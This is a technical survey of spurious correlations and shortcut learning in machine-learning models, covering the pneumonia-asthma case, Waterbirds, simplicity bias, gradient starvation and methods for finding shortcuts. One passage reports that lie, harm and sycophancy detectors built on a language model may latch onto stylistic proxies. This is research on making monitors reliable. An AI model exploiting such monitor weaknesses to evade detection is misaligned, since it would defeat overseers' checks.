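# Spurious correlations in training data and the limits of removing features one at a time

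## Spurious features and the cycle of finding, removing and retraining

A machine-learning model can base its predictions on any feature that accompanies the right answer in its training examples, even one with no real bearing on the task. Researchers call the link between such a feature and the answer a spurious correlation. A model that relies on one can do well in testing and then fail in use. The problem affects image classifiers, text classifiers and reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its further training. A common repair is to find the misleading feature, remove it, retrain the model and look again.

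### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the systems tested produced readable rules, including one that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. Asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that produced the low death rate.

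Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retell the case in *Right for the Right Reasons*, with hospital readmission instead of death as the outcome to predict. They use it to distinguish accurate models, which make mostly correct predictions, from models that are right for the right reasons, whose rules must also generalise well and fit what experts know about the problem.

Ordinary testing measures the first kind. Developers train the model on part of the data and score it on the rest. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data two decades later, they used 9,847 of the 14,199 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. Both parts came from the same records. The asthmatics in the test part had received the same aggressive care as those in the training part, so a model that scored them as low-risk was correct on the test data. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy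 Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the model "is rewarded with high accuracy on test set" for such patterns. He adds that the same model would suit a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair only if someone wants to use it to choose the care. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on test data from the same source as the training data.

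The 1990s project had more accurate models than the rule-based one. On one dataset, its neural networks reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team shelved the networks anyway because, although it knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, it couldn't tell what else they had learned. The readable model of 2015 supported this worry. It had the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got earlier and more aggressive care. According to an AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had not produced a rule about it.

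A model's reliance on spurious features is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face and posture. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

### Waterbirds and the basic terms

A *feature* is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the answer, such as a word, the length of a text or the background of a photograph. A *core feature* determines the answer in the intended task. A *spurious feature* predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably in the conditions where the model is meant to work. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts.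 The distinction matters because a dataset may contain many spurious features that a given model ignores.

The standard teaching example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the background is a spurious feature, while the bird itself is the core feature.

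Each combination of answer and spurious feature is a *group*, so Waterbirds has four. The table below compares two rules on an imaginary training set with 1,000 birds of each kind. One rule uses only the background. The other uses only the bird's shape, which can be hard to make out, so it gets 90% right in every group.

| Group | Images | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 100% | 90% |
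| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| **Average over all images** | 2,000 | **95%** | **90%** |
| **Worst group** | | **0%** | **90%** |

The background rule gets 1,900 of 2,000 images right. It wins on the average and fails on every single bird that is out of its usual place. *Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training set:

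minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(model; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and n the number of images. The sum has no term for groups. If these two rules were the only options, standard training would produce the one that uses the background. The other rule has higher *worst-group accuracy*, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, a common image classifier, on the 4,795 training images, of which only 56 showed waterbirds on land. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. A rule based only on the background would score at most about 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the network must have used some features of the bird as well, though not enough to withstand a misleading background. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the network classified every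 training image correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. The same procedure also produced a gap on a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, with 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

Measuring that gap takes *out-of-distribution data*, which is test data from conditions that differ from the training data. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each kind of bird is on water and half on land, so a model that relied only on the background would score 50%. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training proportions so that the average matches the training conditions. They could balance the test set only because they had made the images themselves. They also balanced the validation set, which developers use to tune a model, and they point out that an ordinary project would have a skewed one,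 which would make tuning harder.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests on Waterbirds in which the mix of species within the rare group changed. Most of the training methods compared had notably lower worst-group accuracy, even though the four group labels stayed the same.

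### What counts as spurious

In Waterbirds, the researchers decided in advance which feature was spurious. That decision is harder with other data, and the field has no agreed rule for making it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the Waterbirds task were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's shape would be spurious.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) collects the definitions of spurious correlation used for text. Under the basic definition, from statistics, two variables are spuriously correlated if they vary together and neither causes the other. A looser definition covers any feature that correlates with a label for no apparent reason. Under another, a feature is spurious if it predicts the label on some examples but not in new contexts. The strictest definition, from *Competency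 Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), treats every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. In the ideal dataset under this definition, every label is equally likely given any one word: p(y | xᵢ) = 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. Even "amazing" in a film review should carry no information about the label by itself, because a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

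These definitions treat the word "not" differently. The dispute arose in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. A simple classifier that used such clues and never saw the premise labelled 67% of one dataset correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

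Whether "not" is spurious depends on the definition. On the causal definition, it is partly spurious. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give the premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis that it "will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, and nobody could tell what the label should be if "not" were blanked out, so the word helps determine the label. But crowd workers' habit of using negation to write contradictions adds a further correlation, which is an accident of how the data was produced. On the no-apparent-reason definition, "not" is not spurious, since the reason for the correlation is obvious, though Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that this test is subjective. On the generalisation definition, the answer depends on the new text, because the correlation will weaken wherever writers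 use negation for other purposes. On the single-word definition, "not" is automatically spurious, as are ordinary words such as "for" and "near", which Gardner and colleagues found to be correlated with labels in the same dataset.

Joshi and colleagues try to distinguish kinds of spurious features using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it, but only in combination with other features. The researchers define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, and acknowledge that this makes nearly every feature in language spurious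 to some degree.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that two tests of a word can disagree: whether the word predicts the label, and whether changing it would change the label. If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, although swapping it for "sushi" would not change the label. If negated and plain sentences are equally common in good and bad reviews, negation predicts nothing, yet removing it flips the meaning. A word correlation that is spurious in the causal sense is always spurious under the single-word definition, but the converse is not true. Neither test gives a reason to treat "not" differently from "delicious". Eisenstein concludes that nobody can say what is spurious without knowledge of the task, which seems right.

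In practice, most researchers use a looser definition of "spurious" than the causal one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by what the word meant in them, with some papers counted more than once. In 44% it meant that a correlation fails to generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that it is unlike human reasoning. Only 4% used a causal definition. One reason to prefer a looser definition is that a correlation can be useful for prediction without being causal. Bell and Wang note that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could predict one from the other quite well even though neither causes the other. They also criticise the generalisation definition because papers rarely specify the new conditions in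 which a correlation should hold, and no correlation holds in all possible conditions.

Researchers keep proposing formal definitions of spurious features. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits an input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. Taken strictly, this definition excludes Waterbirds, because the bird alone determines the label and the background adds no information. Waterbirds fits only if the core part means what a model can actually detect of the bird. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified definition. It instead compares features in pairs and examines which one a model wrongly follows on examples where they conflict.

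The choice affects how to repair a model. Much like "not", asthma in the pneumonia data is relevant to the answer, but its relationship to the answer in the training data is misleading. Deleting the asthma column would stop the model from treating asthmatics as low-risk, but would also discard a real risk factor. Caruana and colleagues mention that an expert could instead edit that one term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a similar concern about balancing whole text datasets, which can remove useful knowledge along with the artefacts.

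### The removal cycle

Once someone has decided that a feature is spurious, the repair follows a routine. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) writes it out as an algorithm for image models. It takes in a biased model and the labelled training data, and returns a corrected model. Put generally, the cycle runs like this:

1. **Find.** Search the model's behaviour for a feature that it relies on and should not.
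2. **Label.** Mark which training examples contain the feature. These marks are *shortcut labels*. In *Reveal to Revise* they also serve to fit a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for the feature, and to locate it within each image.
3. **Remove.** Change the data, the training loss or the model's internal representation so that the model stops using the feature, and retrain where the method calls for it. All such steps count as *feature removal*.
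4. **Test.** Score the corrected model on data with the unwanted feature deliberately planted in it, and measure how much attention the model still pays to it.
5. **Repeat.** Search the corrected model again. Stop when the search finds no more weaknesses.

A follow-up, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), keeps the same outline and adds a smaller loop inside the labelling step. A detector trained on a first batch of shortcut labels finds examples that the first pass missed, and a better detector is then trained on the larger batch.

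The cycle repeats because removing one spurious feature can uncover or even create another. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no". The word would then be associated with the other two classes, so a model could still use it to predict the label, now as evidence against contradiction.

Stopping when there are "no more weaknesses" is the weak part of the cycle, because it means only that this particular search could detect none. In the 1990s, a search through readable rules found the asthma problem but missed the chest pain one. Ross and colleagues propose a loop that needs no prior judgement about which features are bad. After each round, it penalises the model for relying on the parts of the input that mattered most in earlier rounds, and it stops when accuracy drops or the model's explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the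 model with the best reasons for its predictions. On a toy set of tiny coloured images with exactly two workable rules, the first model used one rule, the second used the other, and the third could only guess. The loop had run out of rules, which is more informative than a search that finds nothing. But it penalises good features along with bad ones, and a person still has to choose between them.

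Neither stopping rule involves the core features, so meeting one does not show that the final model uses them, and the value of the procedure depends on whether it does. A Waterbirds classifier that has stopped responding to water may now rely on the bird, or it may rely on another spurious feature that nobody has thought to look for.

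## Why a model learns one feature rather than another

A training set usually contains several features that predict the answer, and a network may use only some of them. Which ones it uses depends largely on how often each feature predicts the answer correctly and how easily the network learns it. Spurious features are often easier to learn, so a network can rely on one even when the core feature predicts better.

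### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is whatever makes a network use the feature more than its predictivity would justify, such as how much of an image the feature fills.

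To vary predictiveness and availability separately, they generated artificial data from a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a potential shortcut that did so at most 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger constant before mixing both features into the input. The constant carries no information about the label, so it would not affect an ideal classifier. But the networks favoured the larger feature when the two were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and a ResNet-18 image classifier favoured the bigger shape.

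Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for an idealised, very wide network with one hidden layer. The network's sensitivity to a feature depends on a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, the 85% feature has more influence if it is more than about 24% more available than the 90% feature.

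The background in Waterbirds behaves like one of these amplified features. As Hermann and colleagues made it more predictive in training, accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on those birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of background or removed the background's colour.

### Simplicity bias

A feature is also easier to learn if it needs only a simple decision rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if one class has positive values and the other has negative values, and four if the classes alternate in five strips along the feature's range.

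In one experiment, networks were trained on data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature was simple, with a single cut separating the classes. The other 49 were more complex, with the classes alternating across five strips. Shuffling the simple feature between test examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once did not change it. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

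It also held for images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a small photograph from CIFAR, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, trained in the ordinary way, all used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. This outcome isn't inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the photograph in the same task, found by treating the top-ranked components of the network's spectrum as its most important features.

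The bias can lower accuracy even on familiar data. In another test, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex seven-strip features were always right. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, accuracy rose to 100%. This is the best case for the removal cycle, because every remaining feature was a perfect predictor and the networks could not switch to another bad one.

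Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, found similar preferences among visual features that were equally useful for the task. Networks tended to rely on colour, and on ethnicity in pictures of faces. They argue that this happens because far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to find a simple one.

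The amount of training data can change which feature a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a complex rule takes 200 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. The complex rule gives a shorter total description only when there are more than 2,000 examples. More data can therefore lead a network to abandon a crude shortcut, but it can also lead the network to learn a complicated and unreliable cue.

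### Gradient starvation

Simplicity and size help explain which feature a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the others later, when it has plenty of training time left. A small logistic regression shows one reason.

The model predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from a weighted sum of two features. In every training example the spurious feature equals 3y and the core feature equals y, so both are perfect predictors and the spurious one is three times as large. With weights w_s and w_c, the quantities that matter are:

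- margin: m = 3w_s + w_c
- loss: log(1 + e^(−m))
- remaining error: p = 1/(1 + e^m), the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer
- change per step, at a learning rate of 1: w_s grows by 3p and w_c grows by p

Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5. After one step, w_s is 1.5, w_c is 0.5 and the margin is 5. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.0067, and p from 0.5 to 0.0067. The core weight grows by p at each step, so its next increase is about 75 times smaller than its first. The table compares this with a model that has only the core feature.

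| Step | Core weight, core feature only | Error p | Core weight, both features | Error p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.378 | 0.50 | 0.0067 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.294 | 0.51 | 0.0063 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.167 | 0.52 | 0.0053 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.094 | 0.55 | 0.0041 |

When the model trains on both features, the core weight would take roughly 670 million steps to reach 2.26, a value it reaches in ten steps when the model trains on the core feature alone. If the spurious feature points to the wrong answer on a new example, the two-feature model gives the right answer a probability of about 1%, compared with 91% for the core-only model.

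Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a network with one hidden layer and a class whose examples all share one feature, while only some also have a second. Suppose a tenth of the examples have the second feature, and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on the class. The network can then be at most 72% confident on an example that has only the second feature, even though that feature never occurs outside the class. They also brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. A network trained on the altered photographs scored 100% on altered test photographs but 43.2% on the originals, which is worse than guessing.

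Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature 1 leaves the network with a weaker response to feature 2. They prove that this happens in a very wide network trained with the usual classification loss, when two features overlap slightly across examples and differ in strength. They compare it to learning from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network that follows the arrows makes no errors on the book, so nothing pushes it to learn chess. In their view the harm lies in the missing chess, since learning the arrows does no damage by itself.

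One of their experiments supports this. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label in training but suggested the wrong label in testing. A network trained the standard way scored 23.7% in testing. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming too confident too early, raised the score to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned the colour, but it also learned the digits' shapes.

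Real data also contains exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, which keep producing error after the network has learned the shortcut. In the two-feature regression, a few exceptions would eventually make the model rely mainly on the core feature, because only then can it classify every example correctly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that this does not always happen. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples with a perfect core feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and ten times as large, and 298 columns of random noise. The model classified all the training data correctly, but even after 50,000 passes its accuracy was below 50% on test data with the shortcut reversed. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Something similar may explain why the network of Sagawa and colleagues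 fit all 56 waterbirds on land in its training data but did badly on new ones.

This result seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models had little bias towards available features. The difference probably lies in the data. In their experiments the classes overlapped, so the loss had a single best solution, which a linear model could reach whatever the size of the features. Puli and colleagues used data that many rules could fit perfectly. In that case gradient descent moves towards the rule with the smallest weights, which favours a large shortcut because the model can use it with small weights.

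The core feature is at an even greater disadvantage if it needs a nonlinear rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network trained on data where the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, alongside a spurious feature that needs only a linear rule. The spurious feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

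### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe the same competition using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. The value may be high for two photographs with the same watery background. In that case, training the network to label one "waterbird" also pushes its output on the other towards "waterbird".

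The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the dataset that training fits independently, each at a speed that depends on its eigenvalue, λ. Under squared-error loss with learning rate η, the share of a pattern still unlearned at time t is e^(−ηλt). If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network still has 63% of the slower pattern to learn when it has 1% of the faster one left.

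Lim and colleagues prove that, in a linear network whose data fall into clusters, patterns that line up with large clusters have large eigenvalues. Shortcuts create large clusters, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on land in Waterbirds, so training fits these first. The advantage lasts after training if the examples within each cluster vary, because the large clusters then still influence the boundary more. This advantage can remain even with a penalty on large outputs, so the preference for small weights that Puli and colleagues identified can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

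The proofs cover linear networks, and the evidence for larger networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues measured how well different labellings matched the top eigenfunctions of a ResNet-18. On Waterbirds, the labelling the network learned matched better than the true labels by 0.015, but the spread over five runs was 0.045. The gap was clearer on their artificial datasets.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a model learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training: β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and 2α − 1 reflects how closely the spurious feature tracks the label. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the model learns that feature faster if it is more than about 11% stronger than the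 core feature.

How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network and the training method. Lim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of dogs and cats whose colour predicted the label. A ResNet-18 that started untrained learned the colour, while one that had already learned about dogs and cats from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, relied more on the animals themselves. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, another training algorithm, on digits with a planted spurious pixel. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias then favoured the digit. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learns features more evenly.

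### A strength score for each feature

A 2026 study of text classifiers tested whether a single number per feature could predict which feature a model would learn. It covered 37 features with two values each, including language, formality, emotional tone, the presence of code, lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim). Each experiment paired two features. For example, a model trained to separate Spanish code from English prose was then tested on English code and Spanish prose. If it grouped the test passages by language, it had learned language rather than the presence of code.

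The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. The author ran each pair in both directions, for a total of 1,326 contests. For example, Spanish went with code in one contest and with prose in the other. All the contests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The author tested two main kinds of classifier, one made by fine-tuning the whole model and the other a probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

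Like a chess rating, the score gives each feature one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the margin of victory in log-odds. A gap of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. When the scores were refitted with one pair left out, they correctly predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. If feature A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C at least 98% of the time.

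Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to catch lies could therefore learn almost any stylistic habit that accompanies the lies in its training data instead. Making the lies more blatant helped fine-tuning somewhat but had little effect on the probes. With a 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmfulness.

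For probes, a feature's strength was roughly how far it shifted the model's average activations. Feature strength in fine-tuning was harder to explain, and the probe and fine-tuning rankings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each ranking held fairly well in other language models. In a smaller test with 21 features, reward models followed the same ranking. When quality and style were correlated in the preference data, a style feature that won the labelling contest also won in the reward model.

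Naming the wanted feature in the prompt moved fine-tuned models towards it in most cases, including most of those where they had favoured another feature. One such prompt asked the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. At the larger model size, this worked even when the named feature was lying. It had little effect on probes, because the instruction changed the model's answer but did not much change how the model represented the passage.

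Adding examples that break the correlation also helped. When one of the two missing combinations was added to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier got the other right in 69% of cases, but it failed systematically once the strength gap passed about 12.7.

A single score doesn't fully predict which feature a model learns, because in some pairs the result depended on the direction of the correlation. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood. When the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, the model learned confidence instead. Whether a model learned sycophancy or hedging also depended on the direction. These reversals occurred almost only with fine-tuning, and the cause was not found. Fine-tuning was also unstable when two features were nearly tied. In about 40% of those runs, the model gave the same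 answer to nearly every input and used neither feature.

The author puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. An AI system ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The author worries most about the passages, which language models wrote and checked.

### What a ranking means for removal

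If features have a rough order of strength, then removing the strongest should lead the model to learn the next strongest. Suppose a team wants to detect lies, and all the lies in its training data are in Spanish and emotional. Say language has a strength of 12, emotional tone 8 and lying 3 (invented numbers). The first classifier detects Spanish. The team balances the languages and retrains, and the second classifier detects emotion. The classifier starts to detect lies only after the team balances emotional tone too. In general, this process takes one round for every spurious feature stronger than the core feature, and a weak core feature such as lying may have many above it.

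This extrapolates from contests between two features, and real datasets have more. The strength study also tested a design with six features and six classes, where the agreement between probes and fine-tuning partly broke down. Features in real data also differ in how well they predict the label, whereas those in the contests predicted it equally well. If removal leaves two features of similar strength, the near-ties suggest that the result may be hard to predict.

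The order in which a network learns its shortcuts is visible in UrbanCars, an image dataset with two planted shortcuts, but that order does not reliably predict their final influence. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. It first learned to call everything a landbird, which is right for most of the training set. It initially learned the background more slowly than the true labels, so the researchers' measure of availability ranked the background below the bird. But by the end of training, the network's predictions followed the background.

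## How spurious features are found

The removal cycle can remove only the features that its search step finds. Search methods need different inputs, ranging from a set of training examples to an outline of every object in every photograph. Some methods reveal a correlation in the data, while others show that a particular model relies on one.

### Training on part of the input

One of the easiest tests hides the part of the input that ought to matter. In natural language inference, a researcher deletes the premise from every example, trains a classifier on the hypotheses alone and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. Nobody can judge whether a sentence follows from a premise they haven't seen, so any advantage over guessing must come from clues in the wording. Gururangan and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and their classifier did much better than guessing.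 *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, a review, describes a similar problem in one conversational question-answering task, where cues in the earlier conversation are enough to guess the right answer up to 84% of the time.

A partial-input test produces a single accuracy figure, which can show that part of the input gives away the label but not which features do. To find those features, researchers have to count which words go with which labels. The test also misses clues that depend on both parts of the input, such as the number of words the hypothesis shares with the premise. And because it uses a new classifier that sees only part of the input, it can't establish whether a model given the full input relies on the same clues. Srikanth and Rudinger make this point in the title of their 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but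 they don't*.

### Clustering heatmaps

An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the model's prediction. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) computed its maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and divides it backwards through the layers in proportion to what each unit contributed. If the score for "horse" is 8 and one unit supplied three quarters of it, that unit gets 6, and the method then divides the 6 among the units below. The final pixel scores add up to 8.

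"Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn" (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on horses. Heatmaps showing which parts of a photograph influenced each prediction highlighted the horse and rider for one classifier, a neural network. For the other, an older type of classifier, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags. Cutting the tag out weakened the older classifier's prediction and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

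Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and the map for a horse without a tag may look perfectly sensible. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore sort the maps automatically, in a procedure called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class and shrink it.
2. Measure how similar the maps are. One formula for two maps h₁ and h₂ is exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖²/2σ²), which gives 1 for identical maps and almost 0 for very different ones. The setting σ controls how quickly similarity falls off.
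3. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting graph to place closely linked maps near each other.
4. Group the maps into clusters, which a person then inspects.

The horse maps formed four clusters. One was for horses with riders, another was for hurdles and other riding scenery, and two were for source tags, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape. The procedure also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding that makes every image square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

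A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but a person still has to work out which feature was responsible. This is hard when features overlap, as when a background texture and a colour cast occupy the same pixels (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). Clustering the maps from a deeper layer can separate such features, because different channels there often respond to different concepts, but people can't read those maps as pictures.

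A single shortcut can also appear in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, look for several such patterns at once. They compare the audited model with a reference model, trained on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the answer, and an attribute model, trained to predict the spurious feature. For each image, they divide each model's heatmap into grid cells and rank the cells by importance. They remove from the other two rankings whatever the reference model's ranking explains, then correlate what remains. A high correlation means that the audited model uses the same regions as the attribute model, beyond what the task accounts for. A similar calculation with the reference and attribute models swapped locates the evidence for the task.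 Finally, they group images with similar patterns.

On chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the spurious feature was the patient's sex. The task maps highlighted the lungs, while the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow and lower regions outside the lungs. On celebrity photographs, the task was to identify hair colour. Of the ten most typical images in one group, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model got nine wrong. This is an extreme case because Achara and colleagues chose to display the two groups out of eight with the highest error rates. A fairer test used the groups to rank new images by risk of error, and the riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors. Masking the shortcut regions was less convincing, as it had inconsistent effects on the gap between groups and widened it on Waterbirds. The method also requires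 labels for the spurious feature, so it can map a suspected shortcut in detail but can't find an unsuspected one.

### Showing people a network's features

Other methods start from what the network has already computed. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, examined a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They take the activations in its last hidden layer and multiply each by its weight for one class, say "hummingbird". Principal component analysis then finds the main ways in which the hummingbird photographs differ from one another. Because the class score is a sum of the weighted activations, it can be rewritten as

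score for class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one component to the score of image x. They call this neural PCA.

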